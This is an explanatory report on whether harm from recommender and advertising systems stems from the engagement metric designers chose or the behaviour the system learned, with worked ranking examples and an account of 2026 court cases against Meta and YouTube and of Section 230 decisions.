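# Who is to blame when a deployed AI system does harm: the metric its designers chose or the behaviour it learned

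## How a chosen metric becomes a system's behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks which items a person sees, and in what order, from far more than anyone could look through. Such systems fill the feeds of Facebook, X and TikTok, the column of suggested videos on YouTube and the front pages of online shops. Advertising systems do similar work for paid messages. Most large systems of both kinds are built to raise a metric, which is a number that people at the company chose, such as the predicted clicks, comments or viewing time for an item. The system learns how to raise the metric from records of what users did before. This training produces a rule for choosing items, called the learned policy, which no person wrote and nobody can read the way a programmer reads ordinary code.

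When a recommendation system does harm, for example by showing a teenager one dieting video after another until she stops eating, the fault may lie in the metric the company chose or in the behaviour the system learned. A court deciding which was at fault, if either, needs some understanding of how training on the metric produces the behaviour.

### From a thousand posts to one feed

In 2010, Facebook ranked posts with a formula that engineers set by hand, not a learned policy. The formula, named EdgeRank, combined the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item (photos ahead of text) and the item's age, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Machine learning soon replaced it, and the large platforms have since settled on much the same sequence of steps as one another.

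When someone opens Facebook, the system first gathers more than a thousand candidate posts, according to *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021). These are the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since the user's last visit, plus some older ones the user never saw. A small, fast model cuts them to about 500 so that larger models have time to score those. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced similar steps through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. X started from some 1,700 posts, by both strangers and accounts the user follows, and a fixed rule dropped anything older than 48 hours.

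Machine-learned models then estimate the chance that the user will like each candidate post, comment on it, share it and so on. X's model produced 15 such estimates per post. According to Narayanan, the method amounts to asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. Users count as similar mostly if they engaged with the same things in the past. The estimates are poor for any single person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts they are shown, and even on TikTok with little more than one in twenty. The estimates are much better across millions of people.

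That leaves a question no prediction can answer, which is how many likes a comment is worth. People at the company answer it by setting ranking weights, and the score of a post is the sum of each weight times the matching predicted chance:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted chance of one action, and each w is that action's weight. The feed shows posts in order of S, highest first. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish forecasting how users will react from the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. Under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. In August 2026 X cut the reply weight to 5.

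Changing such a number takes no retraining. Twitter kept its weights apart from the program code because it adjusted them so often, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found places for 30 weights, each set to zero by default, with the working values stored elsewhere. A plaintiff would want to know which reactions X rewarded, but an outsider could see only which ones it predicted.

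Designers also choose to add the terms together, which lets enough expected likes make up for any lack of expected replies. In a simulation of the 2023 ranker, Li and Gao tried other rules, including one that holds a post back until its predicted replies and quotations pass a threshold. That rule curbed posts linking to unreliable sites, whereas changing the weights did little or made matters worse. Strictly speaking, then, the metric is the whole formula, not only the weights.

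Platforms then apply some hand-made corrections. With the default settings in its 2025 code, X multiplied the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the post was a reply. Facebook adds rules against showing several videos in a row. It also surveys users on whether posts were worth their time and, according to Lada and colleagues, uses the answers when it combines the predictions. Users can also press "Show less", which, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it.

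Companies rely largely on A/B tests to decide whether to deploy a new model or set of weights. They give the new version to a random group of users, leave a control group on the old one, and compare the groups' behaviour, such as how many people open the app on a given day. The test result is a second metric, and it can override the designers' good intentions in choosing the first. According to Narayanan, in early 2021 Facebook trained a model to recognise posts that users would call "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. The amount of objectionable content fell, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. The tests are also usually short. In one of the rare long tests, extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which a test of a few weeks would have missed.

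Users click on what the feed shows them, the company records the clicks, and the next round of training uses those records. The model therefore learns from behaviour that its own earlier rankings helped to cause. For example, people pay more attention to whatever is at the top of a feed, so engineers have to separate a post's appeal from the effect of its position.

X has since come to rely more on training. According to its 2026 release, a single large model predicts the reactions, and X has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the inputs that people had designed. The final score is still a weighted combination of the predictions. Because training now produces more of the system, the weights stand out more clearly as a human decision.

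Advertising follows the same plan with money added. Ads compete for each free slot in an auction, and the highest bid does not always win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives Facebook's formula as the advertiser's bid times the estimated rate at which people will take the action the advertiser wants, plus a term for relevance and quality. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* cites Meta, Facebook's owner, for the same components, and Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score. If one advertiser bids $10 for a sale and the system gives a certain user a 1 per cent chance of buying, while another bids $4 and the chance is 4 per cent, multiplying bid by chance gives 10 cents for the first and 16 cents for the second, so at equal quality the lower bid wins. The platform and the advertiser both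 shape this metric, because the platform writes the formula and the advertiser picks the goal that delivery should serve, as Facebook's *Bidding* explains.

### Two posts and a wrong prediction

In an invented feed, a user can like or comment on either of two candidate posts. Post A, a friend's holiday photo, has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B, a jibe about immigrants, has a 0.04 chance of each. If the company gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30, A scores 0.10 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.40 and B scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.04 = 1.24, so B ranks first. If both weights are 1, A ranks first with 0.11 to B's 0.08, although the posts, the user and the model are the same. With the like weight at 1, B ranks first at any comment weight above 2.

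Suppose the weights are still 1 and 30, but the model overestimated B's chance of a comment, which is really only 0.005. B's true score is then 0.04 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.19, less than half of A's. With accurate predictions, the company's weights would have put the holiday photo first, so B's top ranking came from the prediction error rather than the weights.

| Weights (like, comment) | Chance of a comment on B | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
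|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 30 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.24 | B |
| 1 and 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | A |
| 1 and 30 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.19 | A |
| 1 and 1 | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.045 | A |

If the predictions were right and B still did harm, the metric was misspecified. For example, the designers may have wanted friendly conversation but rewarded comments, so the better the system worked, the more quarrels it showed people. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which led to many sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time. Narayanan thinks advertisements showing earwax and toenail fungus almost certainly have the same origin. So few people click on any ad that a handful of morbidly curious people can make a disgusting picture look like a success. The learned policy did not malfunction in either case. If the model had misjudged B, the policy would have malfunctioned,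 and the company could fairly say that its system failed by its own standard.

A policy misgeneralises when it serves a sound metric in training but pursues something else in use. Suppose the company stops ranking posts by comments and instead ranks them by the chance that a user, asked the next day, will say the post was worth the time. It trains the model on answers from adults in hobby groups, who nearly always said yes to posts with long comment threads, so the model learns to favour long threads. The company then opens the feed to teenagers, whose long threads are mostly pile-ons. The policy still promotes long threads effectively, but users now say the posts weren't worth their time. Random errors about individual posts would average out over thousands of rankings, but these errors all favour long threads, so the feed behaves as if its designers had asked for pile-ons.

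### What else goes into the result

The pile-on example depends on training data, which can matter more than the learning method. Narayanan writes in his Knight First Amendment Institute piece about Twitter that two models that learn by different methods from the same records behave much more alike than two that learn by the same method from different records. Platforms favour plentiful signals, such as watching or swiping, over rarer and more deliberate ones, such as a thumbs-down, so the models learn more from reflexes than from considered opinion. Models also pick up patterns that nobody deliberately put in. Black Netflix users complained that film thumbnails seemed to match their race, and Netflix answered that it never asked for race. Both could be right, because a model can infer something close to race from viewing history.

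People design interface features directly, rather than leaving a system to learn them. Autoplay, endless scrolling, push notifications and public counts of likes can keep a user on an app regardless of the order of the posts. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in the state's suit against Meta, describes an internal presentation from May 2020 with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent", a chain that includes no ranking weight.

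People who publish for a living watch what does well and make more of it. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who described how Fox News deliberately posted divisive items to draw comments. A feed that rewards comments then has more of these items to show, and the publisher is also partly responsible for the harm.

### Why the line blurs

Whoever sets the weights also determines, usually without meaning to, which of the model's mistakes will matter. In the version where the model misjudged post B, correcting the prediction would put A first, but so would leaving the prediction wrong and setting the weights equal. The model was off by only 0.035, and the weight of 30 turned that into 1.05 points of score.

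Training searches the rules a model could learn and keeps one that predicts the recorded actions well, and A/B tests keep the versions that raise the company's numbers. Nobody wrote the learned policy, but the company deployed it because it did well on measures that somebody chose. People also look at the results before they keep a model. Facebook's staff saw how the stronger "bad for the world" model affected app visits and settled for the weaker one, so the bad posts that remained were not a surprise. The company likewise revised weights after studying what its 2018 formula had promoted.

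This argument has a limit, because a test only produces averages of whatever someone thought to measure. A policy that pleases most users but seriously harms a few thousand fourteen-year-olds can still score well. Harm to society at large may be undetectable even in principle, because it affects the control group too.

How much control this leaves engineers is debatable. In a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argued that they have "very little" control over their algorithms' effects because they can adjust only a few settings in an enormously complex system. Three years later, he gave expert testimony in the New Mexico case. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, he explained that the algorithms rank posts by goals that developers set, and that Meta could have set others, such as education, well-being or what users say they value. The two statements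 are compatible, because a company can choose its system's goals and still be unable to predict what the system will do.

### The questions a court asks

Two older legal concepts, negligence and defective design, can be applied to such a system. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, when that failure harms someone to whom the person owed care. A negligence claim therefore examines the company's conduct, including what it knew, what it tested and what it allowed. A claim of defective design examines the product instead. Roughly, a design is defective if it makes a product more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, or if a safer design was available at reasonable cost. American states differ on which test they apply. In such a claim, courts would treat a comment weight of 30 like a badly placed fuel tank in a car, and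 the plaintiff would point to another weight that would have left the feed useful and hurt fewer people. Whether a feed is a "product" at all is disputed.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Classic cases involve polluted rivers and blocked roads, and the usual remedy is abatement, an order to put the nuisance right. In August 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court applied the idea to Meta. Meta's lawyers had raised the comparison to a polluting factory, and the judge adopted it, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and ads as its output, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. New Mexico's nuisance statute also requires that the defendant acted knowingly. The judge wrote of the platforms that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", a phrase that covers both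 the metric and the learned behaviour without separating them.

Each of these claims requires a causal link between what the defendant did and the harm. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The prediction error and the weight of 30 are both but-for causes of the misjudged jibe's place at the top, since removing either one would put the photo there instead, so the test does not distinguish between them. The test fails when several causes would each have been enough alone. Courts then often ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor, meaning that it contributed materially to a harm that also had other causes.

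The New Mexico case shows how much the two tests can differ. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, testified that 21 per cent of the state's children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it but for social media. That figure covers social media in general and does not isolate the effect of Meta or its ranking formula. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court applied the looser test and found that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to the harm, alongside those of other companies. It relied on a state jury instruction under which a cause "need not be the only explanation" but must be a significant link to the harm.

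Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind, even if they could not have predicted the particular teenager or post. The difference between the faults starts to matter here, above all in negligence. Anyone who gives comments a weight of 30 can fairly be expected to ask what people comment on. The pile-ons in the misgeneralisation example are harder to foresee, though a careful engineer would have hesitated to train a model on adults and release it to teenagers.

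Courts, companies and scholars have reached three different conclusions about who is to blame. Some blame the choice of metric, because people made that choice and could have made a different one. Platforms and their defenders argue that a company is not responsible for a learned ranking of other people's posts. They say either that nobody intended what the ranking does or that the company is protected by Section 230, the US statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. Others would hold the company responsible for the harm its system does, whether the metric or the learned behaviour produced it.

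## The case that the company is to blame for choosing the metric

People set the goal of a recommendation system, and training produces whatever behaviour serves that goal. Those who blame the metric argue that if the company could have set a different goal, it is responsible for the behaviour, even if nobody there intended or imagined it. By the same reasoning, a bank that pays its staff for each account they open is responsible when they open accounts that customers never wanted, even though it told nobody to mislead customers, because it chose to reward staff for opening accounts.

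The State of New Mexico made this argument in court when it sued Meta in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the State blamed Meta's "design choices and deceptive statements, not user content" for exposing children to harm. In February and March 2026 a jury heard the claims about deceptive statements, brought under the Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. In May Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, heard the claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, and on 6 August he ruled for the State. Lubin (2026), who testified for the State and so is not a neutral source, notes in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* that no court had found a social media platform to be a public nuisance before.

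Narayanan told the New Mexico First Judicial District Court that Meta could have set other goals for its algorithm, such as what users say they value, and that the same data could be used to pursue them. "Right now it's getting better at showing engaging content," he said, but it could get better at safety instead. He said Meta could also rely less on impulsive signals and measure value over the long run, but he had found that it commonly ran very short experiments.

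This testimony shows that Meta could have chosen other goals. Biedscheid's judgment contains no estimate of how much harm any of them would have prevented, or what Meta would have lost by adopting them. Facebook's own test of ranking down posts that users would call "bad for the world" is better evidence that an alternative was practical, because the company had it running and knew how many visits it lost. However, the test covered users in general, and the New Mexico case was about teenagers.

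The State had an internal Meta research presentation from June 2023 that said "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", presumably the parts of the score that count predicted clicks, comments and similar actions. It also said that teenagers had "worse integrity experiences than adults", integrity being the industry's word for keeping abuse and harmful material off a platform. Neither statement proves that engagement ranking caused the worse experiences. But Meta's researchers knew both facts, and the company could have set the weights for teenagers differently.

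### Adults matched with children

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms recommended children's accounts to sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, if the algorithms predicted that the recommendations would lead to engagement. Nobody at Meta specified that the system should introduce predatory adults to children, but Judge Biedscheid counted these introductions against the company as a result of its "engagement-optimized" design.

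Arturo Bejar ran a safety engineering team at the company until 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. He testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that it will be just as good at this for someone whose interest is "little girls".

Meta had seen this in its own tests. In June 2019 an internal document reported that Instagram suggested similar accounts to people who followed minors' accounts, and showed them photos of teenagers in Explore, its page of recommended posts. The document also reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them, were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, a feature that suggests new contacts, "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections".

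Readers need a comparison to interpret either figure, and the judgment doesn't include one. Without knowing how many teenagers Instagram recommended to ordinary adults, they can't tell whether 26 per cent is unusually high. The 80 per cent comes from an employee's remark in a chat and covers only the connections that Meta had identified as breaking its rules. But if the employee was right, most of those connections began with a suggestion from Meta rather than an adult's own search.

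The system worked as built when it made these matches. It correctly predicted that the adult would want to follow the child and that the suggestion would produce engagement. In this report's terms, the metric was misspecified, so the matches are stronger evidence against the metric than a prediction error would be.

Biedscheid also treated recommendation as the main danger. He wrote that in grooming and sextortion, "the most significant harm" came from the connections the algorithms recommended between adults and adolescents. In sextortion, someone threatens to publish a victim's nude images unless the victim pays or complies. He found that WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, did not contribute to the nuisance, because it recommends neither people nor posts. The comparison is rough, since WhatsApp differs from Instagram in many other ways. The State's own representative testified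 that criminals use Snapchat, which was not a defendant, more than any other platform for sextortion.

It is less clear that a different metric would have prevented the matching. If Instagram had ranked suggested accounts by whether users later said they were glad of the suggestion, which is close to one of Narayanan's alternatives, a predator would have said yes. The child might have said no, but by then the two would already have been in contact, and the answer would have helped only if the formula counted it. A flat rule against suggesting children's accounts to adults they don't know would have done more to prevent the matching, and Meta could have added one without changing the metric.

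Someone who blames the metric can reply that the company also decided what to leave out of the formula. That is fair, but it faults the company for failing to restrain the pursuit of engagement rather than for choosing engagement as the goal. The company could have made the same mistake while pursuing almost any other goal.

### Other causes of the same harm

Meta argued that many things damage the mental health of New Mexico's teenagers, and Biedscheid agreed. He listed abuse, neglect, violence and poor neighbourhoods among the causes, and he accepted that other social media companies shared the responsibility. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, more American teenagers used YouTube (73 per cent) and TikTok (57 per cent) daily than Instagram (50 per cent).

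None of this cleared Meta of liability. Biedscheid relied on *People v. ConAgra*, a 2017 California decision about lead paint, in which the court held companies liable for a nuisance that their wrongful promotion had helped to create, even though other companies had contributed to it. He answered the argument that the state's teenagers were already in trouble with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the full injury. He also gave weight to testimony from school staff that Instagram caused them more problems than any other platform.

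The statistical evidence came mainly from Zachary Ward. He analysed a 2023 survey of the state's school students, adjusted for the other influences the survey had recorded, and reviewed the medical literature. For each problem he estimated the share of affected children who would not have had it but for social media:

| Problem | Group | Share Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | Middle school students | 40 per cent |
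| Symptoms of depression | Young people in the state | 26 per cent |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | Middle and high school students | 22 per cent |
| Symptoms of anxiety | Middle and high school students | 20 per cent |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | Middle and high school students | 15 per cent |

He estimated that one in ten of all children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children who have a concern, he put the share at 21 per cent. Together these figures imply that nearly half of the age group has a concern, so the category must include much more than serious illness.

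Such estimates are only as reliable as the adjustments used to produce them. In 2023, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25 per cent more likely to have attempted suicide. But unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, and a survey taken at one point in time can't separate that explanation from harm caused by social media.

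The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow the same adolescents over time confirm that social media use leads to depression. She also cited experiments in which people who gave up social media or cut down on it were less lonely and depressed.

Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. It found the other three's approach too restrictive because they had not considered the full range of evidence. Biedscheid also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, but that has little to do with whether a study proves cause. A civil court doesn't need definitive proof, so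 Meta could lose even if the three are right about the science.

None of Ward's figures isolates the metric's effect, which would require comparing a feed ranked for engagement with one ranked for something else.

Even without the percentages, Biedscheid wrote, the "highly probable result" of Meta's engagement optimisation was more anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation among teenagers. But his examples were features that "quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours of the day", which seems to describe notifications and like counts more than ranking. He did find that recommendations can create "harmful feedback loops", but he didn't put a number on the damage. His case against the ranking itself is therefore much stronger on sexual exploitation than on mental health.

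### The Los Angeles trial

On 25 March 2026, the day after the New Mexico jury trial ended, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. She blamed the platforms for harms including anxiety, depression and self-harm. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. Thousands of similar suits are pending, and hers was the first to reach a jury.

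She claimed negligence and negligent failure to warn. Tech Policy Press points out that New Mexico had complained about which accounts Instagram recommended, whereas the Los Angeles suit highlighted features such as infinite scroll. Her lawyers also pointed to notifications and autoplay. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents her, blamed executives' "deliberate design choices".

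Before the trial, Meta asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to rule that K.G.M. could not sue over harm from recommended content. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025) explains that Kuhl declined only because California procedure does not let a judge decide part of a claim at that stage. She let the case go ahead over features such as infinite scroll. She reasoned that the scroll could be a cause of harm in its own right, as K.G.M. had testified it was, even if it did its damage by keeping a girl looking at harmful posts.

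The parties then argued about the line between features and content almost every day of the trial, MLex reported. K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, once objected to a single question about content from one of Meta's lawyers, saying it opened the door to questions about how the companies handle content. Kuhl overruled him.

She instructed jurors that they could not hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could hold it liable only for harm from a feature or activity that was "part of the design or operation" of the platform, and only if negligence in that design or operation was a substantial factor in the harm (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*).

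By ten votes to two, the jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), and yes to the same seven about YouTube. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026), and after hearing more evidence they added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total came to $4.2 million.

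Under the instructions, the jury could base that verdict on infinite scroll and autoplay, but not on the choice of which posts to show K.G.M. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* lists recommendation systems among the things her lawyers complained of, so the algorithm was part of their account of how the platforms held her attention. The questions on the verdict form refer only to "design or operation", not to an algorithm or a metric, so nobody can tell which features persuaded the jurors.

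Kuhl took the same position on 9 June, when she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that YouTube used design features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", regardless of content. She made a similar finding about Instagram. The Insurance Journal (2026) adds that, in rejecting the companies' Section 230 defence, she relied on the repeated instructions to jurors not to consider content.

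In her ruling, then, people built the features to get engagement. This supports one part of the case against the metric, that a company can be at fault for pursuing engagement at a child's expense. The jury never had to decide the harder part, whether a company is responsible for behaviour that a system learned, because infinite scroll does what its programmers wrote.

The scroll and the ranking work together. Endless posts picked at random would probably not have held K.G.M.'s attention for long. The jury decided that negligent design was a substantial factor in her harm. Content could have been another, as could her exposure to domestic abuse as a young child, which the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board raised as a reason to doubt the verdict. Calvert, who thinks the verdict wrong, writes that the jury found other people's content was not what harmed K.G.M., but the verdict form contains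 no such finding.

YouTube filed its notice of appeal on 13 July 2026, less than a week after Meta, and neither company had yet made its detailed arguments, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's spokesperson said the company expects to win because the plaintiffs' theory tries to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. If an appeals court agreed, it could throw out the verdict without deciding whether the features had hurt K.G.M.

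### Almost everything is built to hold attention

The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky objects that the complaint about social media applies to every other medium too. In a column that Calvert quotes, he wrote that video games keep people playing and that novels and television series use cliffhangers. If building something to hold attention is wrongful, then thriller writers are also acting wrongfully.

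A feed differs from a thriller because a novelist writes one ending for every reader, while Meta's system adjusts to each user based on that user's behaviour. Meta also researched the weaknesses of its youngest users, which novelists don't usually do with their readers. Its "Teen Fundamentals" presentation of May 2020 described the teenage brain as about 80 per cent mature and teenagers as "very vulnerable" because of their appetite for novelty and reward. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3 per cent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use.

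This makes Meta's position worse than a novelist's, but most of it concerns the audience and what the company knew, so it would count against Meta under any metric that kept teenagers on the app too long. The engagement metric also does some good. Biedscheid accepted that Meta's platforms help people keep up with friends and small businesses find customers, and the same ranking presumably contributes to those benefits.

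Both judges qualified their criticism of the pursuit of engagement. Biedscheid objected to optimising it "in ways that are detrimental to teenagers' health", and Kuhl wrote of engagement "to the point of creating addiction". Their criticism therefore doesn't apply to the thriller. But it also means that a plaintiff who wants to blame a ranking metric has to prove that the metric did the harm, and Ward's comparison of social media with no social media can't prove that.

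### What Meta told the public

The New Mexico jury's $375 million award against Meta was a penalty for misleading people, though news reports often combine it with the state's other award into a single sum of $942 million. Jurors heard about the platforms' risks because they had to decide whether Meta had disclosed them. But to count the violations, the judge asked them how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. They could have reached the same result against a company that showed posts in date order, with no engagement metric, if it had hidden equally serious risks.

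Meta denies misleading anyone. Its lawyers said the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, but admitted that some gets through (WTOP, 2026).

The nuisance judgment, for the other $567 million, depends partly on the same failing. Biedscheid treated the 75,000 violations as further evidence that Meta had acted unreasonably, though he wrote that his other grounds were enough without them. He also called the company's inadequate disclosures "a significant contributing cause" of the nuisance. In Los Angeles, five of the seven questions on each verdict form were about the failure to warn. A company that kept its engagement metric but warned families plainly would have had a better defence in both states.

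A warning would have done much less to stop Instagram from matching adults with children. It might have led some parents to keep their children off the platform, but the system would still have suggested the remaining children's accounts to adults who were looking for them. The fault for that harm lies in what Meta's formula rewarded and what it failed to rule out, regardless of what the company told the public.

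## The case that a learned ranking is not the company's wrong

Social media companies argue that their systems apply one rule to every post and every user. If one person opens Facebook and sees bread recipes while another sees militia videos, the feeds differ because the two people clicked on different things in the past. Nobody at Facebook picked militias for the second user, and somebody outside the company made the videos. On this account, the blame for any harm lies with the people who posted the material and the people who acted on it.

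In April 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered this defence in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a suit seeking at least $150 billion from Meta. The plaintiffs were Rohingya refugees, members of a largely Muslim minority whom soldiers and civilians had driven from their villages in Myanmar. According to the court's opinion, they alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted "toxic posts" since 2009 because users were more likely to interact with them. Judge Ryan Nelson illustrated the claim with a user who posts a recipe for Rohingya fish curry and then a false story about Rohingya conspiracies. The second post draws furious comments, so Facebook shows it to more people, and the user learns to write more posts like it.

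The refugees blamed a formula that rewarded whatever people responded to. They didn't allege that Meta preferred hateful posts, so their case was almost entirely against the metric. The court dismissed the suit even though it had to assume that their account was true. In a passage that the Lemkin Institute quotes, Nelson wrote that the court could not hold Meta "responsible for the unfortunate realities of human nature".

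Human nature is only part of the explanation, though. A formula that doesn't use a post's subject can still favour some kinds of post over others. For example, a high weight on comments favours jibes over holiday photos. The companies can fairly say that their formulas are neutral between opinions, but it is much harder to say that they are neutral between kinds of post, such as recipes and rumours.

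How much neutrality helps a company also depends on what the plaintiff has to prove. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that their algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", matching any post with any user likely to view it. Aiding a crime requires knowing participation, and a system that treats Islamic State videos like any others suggests that nobody at the company meant to help. Negligence does not require knowing participation, since people can be careless about a result they never wanted. Taamneh is therefore a weaker defence against a negligence claim like K.G.M.'s.

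### What Section 230 covers

Most companies in these cases rely instead on Section 230, which can protect them even if they were careless. Congress passed it in 1996, after courts had ruled that by removing some posts, online services became liable for others they failed to remove. Those decisions gave services a reason to remove nothing, as the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) recounts.

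The defence has three conditions. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue must come from someone else. Facebook and TikTok plainly meet the first. Courts decide the second by asking what the company would have had to do to meet the duty it supposedly broke, whatever the claim is called. If it would have had to review, edit or take down other people's posts, the claim treats it as a publisher.

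The third condition fails if the company made a "material contribution" to what made the content unlawful. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, the Ninth Circuit held that the site had done this by making users answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that the site's blank comment box was not a material contribution, because it was a neutral tool that users could fill as they liked. Companies now describe ranking algorithms as neutral tools too. The comparison is imperfect because a ranking algorithm, unlike a blank box, affects how many people read what a user writes.

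In Force v. Facebook (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted the companies' view of ranking. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families said that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas find an audience. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where material goes and who is likely to see it, and that Facebook did not stop being a publisher by using algorithms to do this well. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part because he thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends a message of its own.

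Judges disagreed in the same way in the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered M.P.'s father and eight other people in a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015, and M.P. said that Facebook had helped to radicalise him. Judge Barbara Keenan found a "fatal flaw" in her claims because they attacked how the algorithm "sorts, arranges, and distributes third-party content", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Section 230 Suit Brought by Hate Crime Victim's Child* (2025) reports. Judge Allison Jones Rushing dissented in part. According to MediaPost's *Shooting Victim's Family Asks SCOTUS To Revive Claims Against Meta*, she wrote that recommending a group or a contact "is Facebook's own speech, for which it can be held liable". The majority answered that M.P. had not alleged that Facebook recommended a specific hate group to Roof. The court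 also held that M.P. had no claim under South Carolina law even without Section 230, as Meta (2025) pointed out in its brief to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025, the Insurance Journal reported.

The Rohingya lost on similar grounds. They had framed their case as a complaint about a badly designed product, but under the Ninth Circuit's precedents "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even if the user never asked for the content. This reasoning would apply even if the ranking had not been learned. If Meta's engineers had written a rule by hand that put the most-commented posts first, they would still have been arranging other people's posts. Under these decisions Section 230 protects the choice of metric as well as the learned behaviour, and a company doesn't need to show that nobody intended the result.

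### Which features a court can reach

The Ninth Circuit's precedents also governed the federal suits over social media addiction, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees in Oakland, California. In November 2023 she went through the plaintiffs' complaints one feature at a time. She held that Section 230 barred some as grounds for a product liability claim, and let others go ahead:

| Barred by Section 230 | Allowed to proceed |
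|---|---|
| Using algorithms to promote addictive engagement | Failing to verify users' ages properly |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Failing to give parents effective controls |
| Giving the feed no end | Giving users no way to limit their own time |
| Setting no default limit on the length of a session | Making accounts hard to delete |
| Timing notifications about other people's posts to draw users back | Making it hard to report predators |

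She asked whether a company could fix the problem without changing how it published other people's posts. She barred the claim about default time limits because they would make the company show people less, but not the claim about optional timers, which leave the decision to the user. The distinction is a fine one, since both would serve the same purpose for a teenager who can't stop scrolling.

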